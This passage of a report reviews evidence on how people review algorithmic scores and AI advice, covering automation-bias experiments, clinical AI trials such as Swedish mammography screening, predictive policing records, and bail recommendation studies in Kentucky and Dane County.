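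This is discouraging for lending if the underwriter sees only the data that went into the score. A good model will usually predict default better than she can from the same data, so many of her overrides will be mistakes. Her overrides are more likely to be right if she has information that the model did not use, such as why an applicant missed four payments. But the meta-analysis measured performance at the task, so it does not show whether people made decisions fairer.

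### Tests of possible remedies

In a second experiment in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tried to improve how people use scores. They asked 1,156 people to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases. Some saw no score and some saw only the score, while the rest saw the score with one of four changes:

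- **Answering first.** Participants made their own prediction, then saw the score and could revise it.
- **Explanation.** The screen showed which facts had raised or lowered the score.
- **Feedback.** After each prediction, participants learned what the defendant or borrower had actually done.
- **Default.** The form already had the score filled in as the answer, and participants could change it.

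Every version except feedback reliably made people more accurate than having no score, and answering first worked best for both defendants and loans. But none of the changes enabled participants to judge how accurate the score was, or to rely on it more when it performed better. Participants also still used the score in a racially biased way when judging defendants. Green and Chen could not test for this in lending, because the loan records did not include race.

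These results are disappointing because the Commission's interviewees had asked for both feedback and better explanations. Participants in the feedback group learned the outcome at once, which no bank can offer because a borrower may take years to default. Forty cases may also be too few to learn from, since a default by a borrower with a 30% risk does not show that the prediction was wrong. The explanations could have stopped people from counting a criminal record twice, but they did not eliminate the racial bias.

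*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) also found some benefit in making people think before they see the advice. It tested several ways of doing this with 199 participants. These methods reduced overreliance on AI compared with just showing people its advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose software based on what its staff liked might reject the most effective design.

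Accountability can also help, depending on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The same benefit may not extend to underwriters whose bank judges them by the number of files they close.

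Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested a way to reduce bias. Before screening the résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with particular qualities. Taking the test made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and status. The gain is encouraging, but these participants took the test immediately before screening. A bank would need to know whether the effect lasts until the following week, and whether it still occurs when people take the test a second or third time.

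### What short experiments leave out

Random assignment lets these researchers conclude that a score changed people's decisions, but it is much harder to estimate how large the change would be at work. The bankers in the Commission's study earned an average of €4.40, and an applicant they turned down lost a few euros at most. With someone's house or liberty at stake, people might check scores more carefully, or they might be more afraid of overriding a score that later proved right.

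The sessions were also short. Half the participants in Green and Chen's first experiment finished the whole task in 12 minutes or less, which is under half a minute per defendant. The underwriter with 240 refusals a day has longer for each, but she works through them all day, day after day. After months of seeing mostly sound scores, she may stop looking for bad ones. Dell'Acqua found signs of such inattention in an experiment with recruiters, and called it "falling asleep at the wheel".

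Another limit, which matters more for rights, is that neither group of participants could telephone an applicant or read a letter from a hospital. The Commission's researchers deliberately gave participants the same information about applicants as the models had. Green and Chen's participants saw the facts behind the score, plus race and gender. The experiments therefore tested whether people can correct a score by looking at the same facts again, as the two-minute underwriter does, but not whether they can correct it after a hearing in which the applicant supplies facts that the model lacks.

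Evidence from a working recruitment service is more favourable to human review. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment tasks from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. An AI suggested candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could use or ignore the list before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared how often suitably qualified women and men were selected, with a ratio of 1 meaning equal rates. The ratio was at most 0.699 for the AI's lists alone and rose to 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them.

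Two features of Jobindex may have helped. Its system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters had less opportunity to favour one gender than the professionals in the Commission's study had. Recruiters could also search for candidates the AI had missed, instead of only accepting or rejecting its suggestions. But they chose when to consult the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the improvement may partly reflect differences between jobs. Jobindex could test this by randomly choosing which vacancies come with an AI list.

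## Experiments and trials with clinicians who use diagnostic AI

Medical researchers have already run randomised trials of the kind that Jobindex could run, including one on more than 100,000 patients. They have also planted errors in the advice given to doctors to see whether the doctors notice. The doctors in these experiments have been trained for the task, unlike most of the people who predicted defaults or rearrests online, so they should be good at catching a machine's mistakes.

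### Wrong advice on scans

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating to show with each image, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI.

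| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Part of this drop in accuracy came from losing the help of a correct suggestion. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and real products make far fewer mistakes than the 12 in 40 in this experiment. But rarer errors can be harder to catch, both for radiologists and for underwriters who see mostly sound scores.

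A missing alert can also mislead doctors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Unlike a wrong mark, a missing alert gives readers nothing on the screen to check and no cue to look harder at the image.

Experience protected doctors from AI errors better in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, than in the mammogram experiment. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the difference between the two experiments may be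 due to chance or to the task.

Doctors may also be reacting to advice in general rather than to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The Dutch experiments on teachers' jobs had similar results.

### Explanations, training and warnings

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations keep doctors from being misled by a biased model. They gave hospital clinicians written cases with predictions from a model they had made systematically biased. The clinicians became less accurate, and showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias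 and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

A more recent experiment reflects better on doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Each saw 12 cases, and the AI was wrong on two or three of them. Some physicians saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and with it their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions with a language model's explanation misled members of the public, who had an easier task, but the physicians largely resisted them. The physicians did best with the prediction alone, according to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on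 user expertise*.

That resistance may be partly due to the difficulty of the task, since a physician who gets about one case in nine right has little accuracy to lose when the AI is wrong. Physicians also did worse on the cases where the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This supports making doctors answer first, as Green and Chen's experiments did for risk scores.

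Advice from language models can be more persuasive because it comes as a fluent argument. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect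 of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

A warning about the particular case seems to work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) repeated the design with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The traffic light showed them which recommendations to check most carefully, which a standing message that AI can be wrong does not do.

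Planted errors probably make this method look more effective than it is, though. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers but not those of the three models behind the traffic light, so the light could flag mistakes that those models would never have made. Models trained on similar material may make the same natural mistakes, and then the light would be green even though the answer was wrong, and the doctor would get no warning.

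### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the AI's errors. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues instead used a chest X-ray model's real predictions to study why doctors gained so little from them. They recruited 227 professional radiologists and varied whether each saw the model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior specialists.

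The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but on average became no more accurate, because the predictions improved accuracy when they were confident that nothing was wrong and reduced it when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray. In the model that best fitted the data, a radiologist's final judgment follows roughly this rule, where odds are the chance that disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

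log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(her own odds) + 0.26 × log(factor by which the AI's evidence changes the odds)

Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI's estimate is also 40%, based on the same shadow, so it gives her no new evidence and she should keep her estimate. But going from the 10% base rate to 40% multiplies the odds by six. If she counted the AI's estimate as new evidence at full weight, she would multiply her own odds by six and reach 80%. With the weights in the formula, she reaches about 53%, and so judges the abnormality more likely than not.

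The low weight makes her estimate less accurate when the AI has evidence she hasn't used. Suppose she puts the chance at 30% and the AI, relying on different signs, puts it at 1%. The combined evidence would justify about 4%, but the formula leaves her at about 20%, and she may order a test that the patient does not need.

### Dividing the cases

If doctors combine their evidence with the AI's this badly, it can be better to divide the cases between them than to have them share each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given how confident the AI was. When the AI was confident that disease was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction. When it was unsure, radiologists did better, usually without seeing the prediction. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI. Even when the researchers gave missed diagnoses extremely heavy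 weight, their calculation assigned radiologists only 51% of the cases for one common finding, mostly to read without AI.

This result depends on the mistakes radiologists made. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have given them the AI's prediction in many more cases, so better training could change the result. The calculation also covers only one finding at a time, while a radiologist looking for a collapsed lung may happen to notice a fractured rib.

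Other work supports dividing cases between AI and people. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found it best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. They would still show people the AI's prediction, though they found that this added almost nothing. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed that radiology departments separate the roles of AI and radiologists, for instance by allocating scans according to complexity (Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*).

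### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

In the largest trial of using AI to divide radiologists' attention among cases, a radiologist still read every examination. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read each lower-risk examination, and two read each of the highest-risk ones.

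| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez reports that the number of readings fell by 44.2%. The standard procedure uses two readings per woman, so the AI group needed about 1.1, which implies that roughly nine in ten women had a single reader. The second radiologist had apparently been adding little for most women, and hospitals could spend the time saved on difficult scans or talking to patients.

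Per 100,000 women, radiologists with AI found about 140 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only about 21 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on cancers appearing between screenings, and it succeeded. Doctors might otherwise have caught some of the other extra cancers at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

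It also tested the sorting and the detection support together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Sorting may itself affect how radiologists read scans. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an abnormality when their pile contains more cancers than usual. The reverse could happen with a low-risk pile, where only one person reads each scan and can catch what the software missed.

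Doctors' habits can also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as an American hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted almost everything. The radiologists may have learned that the software was good, or they may have stopped checking. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which gives some reason to suspect that they stopped checking, but patients' mortality did not change.

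### Skill after routine use of AI

A doctor can correct diagnostic software only if she can still do the work without it. In colonoscopy, software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. In one randomised trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software, compared with 40.4% without it.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

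The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so doctors may have been busier. More than half of the later procedures used AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined earlier. The fall was also larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average.

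Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss of skill. Doctors who had come to expect a marker on the screen may have looked less carefully without it and recovered after a few weeks. But the possibility of a lasting loss matters for any safeguard that relies on switching off faulty software, because patients would then depend on the doctor's unaided skill. A hospital could test for such a loss by having doctors do a random share of procedures without AI, although those patients might have a lower chance of detection.

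### When the errors fall on one group

AI that diagnoses skin disease tends to be less accurate on darker skin, according to *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which combined 18 studies. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care, but advised caution because data on darker skin were limited (*Man, Machine, or Both?*, 2026).

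When diagnostic AI makes more errors for one group of patients than another, a doctor who checks it has to catch a larger share of that group's errors to equalise the results. Suppose the AI is wrong about 10 of every 100 light-skinned patients and 20 of every 100 dark-skinned patients. If the doctor catches half the errors in each group, five light-skinned and ten dark-skinned patients still get the wrong diagnosis, so the error rate for dark-skinned patients is still double. To reduce it to five in 100 as well, she would have to catch 15 of the 20 errors, or three-quarters.

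Doctors may be least able to check AI advice for the patients they already diagnose least accurately. Northwestern University's *New study suggests racial bias exists in photo based diagnosis* (2024) describes an experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues in which physicians working without AI were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Assistance from an AI that performed fairly across skin tones widened this gap for primary care physicians, by five percentage points according to Derm.city, but not for specialists. Groh suggests that specialists could compare the advice with their deeper knowledge, while primary care physicians accepted it when they recognised the pattern.

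The experiment by Xu and colleagues had a better result. Their AI, which had been trained to perform similarly on light and dark skin, reduced the gap in diagnosis. They balanced skin tones among the cases, including those with wrong predictions, so physicians' resistance to those predictions did not come only from catching errors on light skin. But neither experiment gave doctors a model that was markedly worse for one group, which many of them may face in practice. The results support fixing the model first, and leave it uncertain whether doctors could compensate for an unfixed one.

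A doctor could adjust her scrutiny only if she also knew how accurate the software is for each group. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), an economic model of an American anti-discrimination rule, assumes that doctors know this from validation results or experience. But it is hard to learn from experience, because a doctor sees one patient at a time and may never find out which diagnoses were wrong. Making her liable for unequal errors would be fair only if the supplier or the hospital had given her the accuracy figures for each group.

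Even a careful doctor cannot detect some errors that affect groups unequally. Sánchez describes an American program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Predicting costs was the mistake, because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as less in need. Researchers estimated that predicting illness instead would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

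### Whether insisting on a human reading could cost lives

Suppose software working alone finds 92 of every 100 treatable cancers, but radiologists who review its results find only 88 because they wrongly dismiss some of its alerts. If the law requires this review, four more of every 100 patients miss an early diagnosis, and some of them may die. The review could save lives overall only if radiologists corrected more of the software's mistakes than they introduced.

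There is evidence that doctors using AI can diagnose less accurately than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current language models are far more capable than GPT-4, and the X-ray model that outperformed most of the radiologists in Agarwal's study dates from 2019. Requiring a doctor can also leave patients unscreened. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, software that screens for eye disease without a specialist detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. If a specialist had to confirm every image, clinics without one could not offer the test on the spot.

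However, none of these studies measured deaths. In Goh's trial, someone had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts, which is a large part of diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites later work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models if they have training or use them within a well-designed process. The Swedish trial removed the second reader for most women, but every woman still had a first reader. The objection therefore succeeds against requiring a doctor to read everything, but it does not show that hospitals can already do without radiologists in breast screening.

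Defenders of human review reply that someone must answer for a wrong diagnosis. At present that is usually the doctor, who, as Sánchez explains, may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows wrong advice and for ignoring available information if she rejects correct advice. This could push her towards whichever choice is easier to defend in court. But, as with the senior officer in Durham, the person responsible need not handle every case. A hospital could name a senior doctor who decides which scans the software may clear alone and answers for its mistakes.

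The need for consent is a reason to let patients choose whether a radiologist reads their mammograms, rather than to require it for everyone. Some women want a radiologist, but others may prefer the software if it is more accurate, and compulsory review overrides their preference. To choose sensibly, patients would need to know how well the software performs for people like them and how long they would wait for a radiologist.

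Unusual cases are the best reason to keep doctors involved. Zewe reports that in the skin experiments AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained unrelated features. The radiologists in Agarwal's study also benefited from clinical histories that the AI did not have. A doctor who knows that a patient has just returned from abroad, or has had a transplant, may recognise a disease that the software was never trained to find.

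Even so, this is a reason to send doctors the unusual cases rather than every scan. But software may give a high confidence score to a case because it failed to detect what is unusual about it, and then no doctor sees the scan. Hospitals would need other ways for a scan to reach a doctor, such as a request from the patient or her family physician. They would also need doctors who had seen enough ordinary scans in training to recognise an unusual one.

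## Records of police, court and lending systems in use

Records of systems in use show how people treated real scores when someone's liberty or home was at stake, which the short experiments could not. Working out whether those people were right takes some care. A hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient had cancer, but police forces, courts and lenders find it harder to check their software's predictions, because acting on a prediction often prevents them from seeing whether it was right. They can't observe whether a detained suspect would have offended if released, or whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan.

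### Chicago's list and Geolitica's boxes

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department piloted a list of 426 people whom its software rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received the names with little guidance on how to use them, and the evaluation suggested that some officers used the list to find suspects after shootings.

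Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list, so the software missed more than 99% of them. But three deaths among the 426 people listed is almost 50 times the rate for Chicago as a whole, which means the software had identified people in unusual danger. Reviewing the names more carefully would not have let an officer protect either group, since she had no help to offer the people on the list and no way of seeing who was missing from it.

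Chicago's police department scored nearly 400,000 people. It dropped the program in November 2019, and two months later the city's inspector general criticised it for unreliable scores, poor officer training and the use of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold software that predicted where particular crimes would occur during a shift and marked those places as small boxes on a map. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of the software's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them, under 0.5%, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. A police captain said he did not believe the force had used the software much, if at all. The company closed at the end of 2023.

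A low success rate is partly to be expected when predicting rare events in small boxes, and the fair comparison is with what the police would have done otherwise. In earlier trials with the police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded the company, found that the software's boxes captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by police analysts. Software can beat an analyst and still send officers to a quiet street nearly every time. Officers in Plainfield mostly ignored the boxes, so the low success rate there can have little to do with patrols scaring off criminals, which defenders of such software sometimes give as the reason a prediction fails.

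### How patrols create the data for the next prediction

Crime-prediction software learns from recorded offences, and some offences are recorded only because an officer was there to see them. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 52 offences in District A and 48 in District B. The police send eight of their ten patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime. Each patrol finds five offences a month that nobody would otherwise have reported.

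| Each month | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Offences committed | 100 | 100 |
| Offences that residents report | 20 | 20 |
| Patrols | 8 | 2 |
| Offences that patrols find | 40 | 10 |
| Offences recorded | 60 | 30 |

After a year, the records contain 772 offences in District A and 408 in District B. The gap has grown from four, which could have been chance, to 364, and the software's data now look like excellent evidence that District A is more dangerous.

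The severity of this problem depends on how police assign patrols and who reports the crime. If the police divided their patrols in proportion to past records, District A would get 5.2 of them and record 46 offences, against 44 in District B, so the gap would slowly close. This correction depends entirely on residents' reports. For an offence that residents never report, such as most drug possession, the same rule would produce 26 records in District A and 24 in District B, and the 52:48 split would persist. PredPol said that it left drug offences out of its predictions for this kind of reason. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published version of PredPol's algorithm to drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at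 similar rates.

A commander who reviews tomorrow's map cannot notice any of this. She sees, correctly, that District A had twice as many recorded offences last month. She sends the patrols and they find crime, which seems to confirm that the software was right. The evidence against the map is the offences that nobody recorded, 70 a month in District B compared with 40 in District A, and she cannot find them by examining one prediction, however closely. To find them, someone would have to survey residents about crimes they had suffered, or send some patrols to places chosen at random and compare the results.

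Scores that predict whether an individual will be arrested have the same problem. Someone in District A is more likely to have a police record than someone in District B who behaves identically. A custody officer who checks a "high" rating against the file will find the same arrests that produced the rating.

### Police systems in Britain and India

British police forces can still use kinds of profiling that the EU's AI Act bans. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published its findings on the gaps in British law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee noted that public bodies already use AI for predictive policing and that Britain has no prohibitions like those it recommends. The committee wants an AI Bill that would ban some uses,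 including inappropriate profiling, and require high-risk systems to be approved before use.

According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee also said that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the output properly. Independence is a useful addition to the European regulators' test of authority and competence, because a custody officer may have the authority to depart from a rating and still expect trouble from her sergeant if she does.

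The committee relied mostly on written submissions and hearings, so its report is stronger on the law than on what officers do. In 2022, a House of Lords committee looked more closely at the justice system and found evidence that many users of such technology were not engaging meaningfully with its output, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*. The Lords committee asked the government to commission research on how predictions affect decisions. The government had two months to answer the 2026 report, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

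*Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) describes reporting on a police database in Bristol by the journalism unit of Liberty, the civil liberties group where Cardoso works. Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police had filled the database with data on more than 90% of the city's population, including mental health records, housing status and whether children got free school meals. They used it to build models that gave adults and children risk scores. Two of the models ran for years before the authorities quietly shut them down because the scores were inaccurate and unfit for use.

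Somebody did eventually check those two models, whereas many forces could not show that anyone had checked theirs. The police also had an ethics group to review their AI systems, but a records request in 2023 revealed that it had not met. The explanation given was that no potential ethical issues had come up with any model. It is hard to see who could have identified such issues if the group responsible for finding them was waiting for someone else to do it. People in Bristol could not have raised them, because nobody had told them about the scores. Liberty's account does not give the number of decisions that relied on the scores or how often staff disregarded them.

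Officers can also miss errors that would have been easy to check. Cardoso reports that in 2025 West Midlands Police banned fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match after relying on false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, that nobody had properly checked. Unlike a risk score, a claim about past violence at a match is either true or false, and officers might have been able to check it with one phone call.

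Police in Delhi, India, have mapped crime using records of emergency calls. *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* (Marda and Narayan, 2020) found several sources of bias in those records, including who calls the police and how staff classify what callers tell them. Call records do not depend on patrols in the way that records of drug arrests do, but an area may look safer than it is if people there distrust the police and call them less.

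Delhi Police also use facial recognition. In 2022 they told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that they treat a similarity of 80% or more as a positive match and look for corroborating evidence when it is lower. The percentage measures how alike the software rates two faces, not the share of matches that are correct. In a large enough database, many innocent people could resemble a suspect that closely, but under this rule officers take more care with weaker matches, which they are less likely to act on.

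Newer Indian systems assist with investigations instead of predicting crime. In December 2025 Maharashtra announced that it would extend MahaCrimeOS AI, which it developed with Microsoft, from 23 police stations to all 1,100 in the state. The software helps officers extract information from documents and suggests investigative steps. Little public evidence shows how often officers in India reject such systems' suggestions.

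### A recommendation as cover

American bail courts keep much better records. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions, often with a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Kentucky's judges already had these scores when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk.

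Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. High-risk cases received no new recommendation, so they show what would probably have happened without one. Compared with those cases, decisions not to require money rose by 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The policy also required judges to look at the scores, so part of that rise may have come from judges who had not done so before. Albright estimates that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

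The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for software to see that these defendants were low risk. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the official advice can share the responsibility with whoever designed it.

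A judge who fully understands the score and has full authority to depart from it may still follow it because departing is riskier for her. This influence is different from automation bias, and training her in the software's limits would not reduce it much.

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the same reform changed bail decisions much more than releases, partly because many defendants can pay a small bail anyway. Judges then gradually returned towards their old habits. Criminal Legal News' *risk assessment tools perpetuate inherent biases and prejudices* reports an initial 13% rise in people released before trial, more than half of which had disappeared by 2016. A study that stopped after one year would have given a misleading picture of how much the judges relied on the scores.

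### Judging an override when the outcome is missing

Whether judges were right to depart from the scores depends on what the defendants would have done if released, which courts can observe only for those they release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It affects every comparison between a judge and an algorithm, because outcomes may be missing for the defendants on whom the two disagree.

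Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and judges see the score for only one group. Without the score, they require bail from 250 people, and police rearrest 220 of the other 750. With the score, they require bail from 260 people, and police rearrest 215 of the other 740. Let *N* be the number in each group whom police would have rearrested if the judges had required bail from nobody. *N* is unknown but should be about the same in both groups.

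- Without the score, *N* − 220 of the 250 people who had to post bail would have been rearrested, so the other 470 − *N* faced bail needlessly.
- With the score, the same calculation gives 475 − *N*.

The score therefore prevented five mistaken releases and caused five needless demands for bail, whatever *N* is. The court can tell whether the score changed the total number of mistakes its judges make, even though it cannot know that total.

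Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a defendant, including age but mostly about criminal history. A formula turns its scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Judges received a printout if the case number ended in an even digit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues then compared the decisions using a method based on the same reasoning as the example above (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

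| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Judges who saw the recommendation overrode it in 24.5% of cases. Judges who had not seen it still agreed with it about 70% of the time, because they were looking at similar facts. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An override rate is therefore little evidence of independent judgment unless one knows how often the same people would have disagreed without seeing the advice. Organisations that introduce a score for every case at once can never find this out.

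The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have made the decisions worse, mostly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the judge with a large language model, though current models are much more capable than those of 2024. These are interim results from one county. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and likewise concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

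The trial also could not show how judges would behave if they had never seen the tool. A judge who reads the printout in half of her cases may start to apply its logic in the other half, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways and to examine how a trial's design choices affect its result.

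### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the US mid-Atlantic region. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

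A judge might override the software simply because she wants to release more people, which reflects her values rather than her skill. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm also had to release 80, starting with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of these people, so their outcomes were missing. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone with a low enough score. The outcomes of those defendants give a reasonable estimate of how similar people would have behaved if released.

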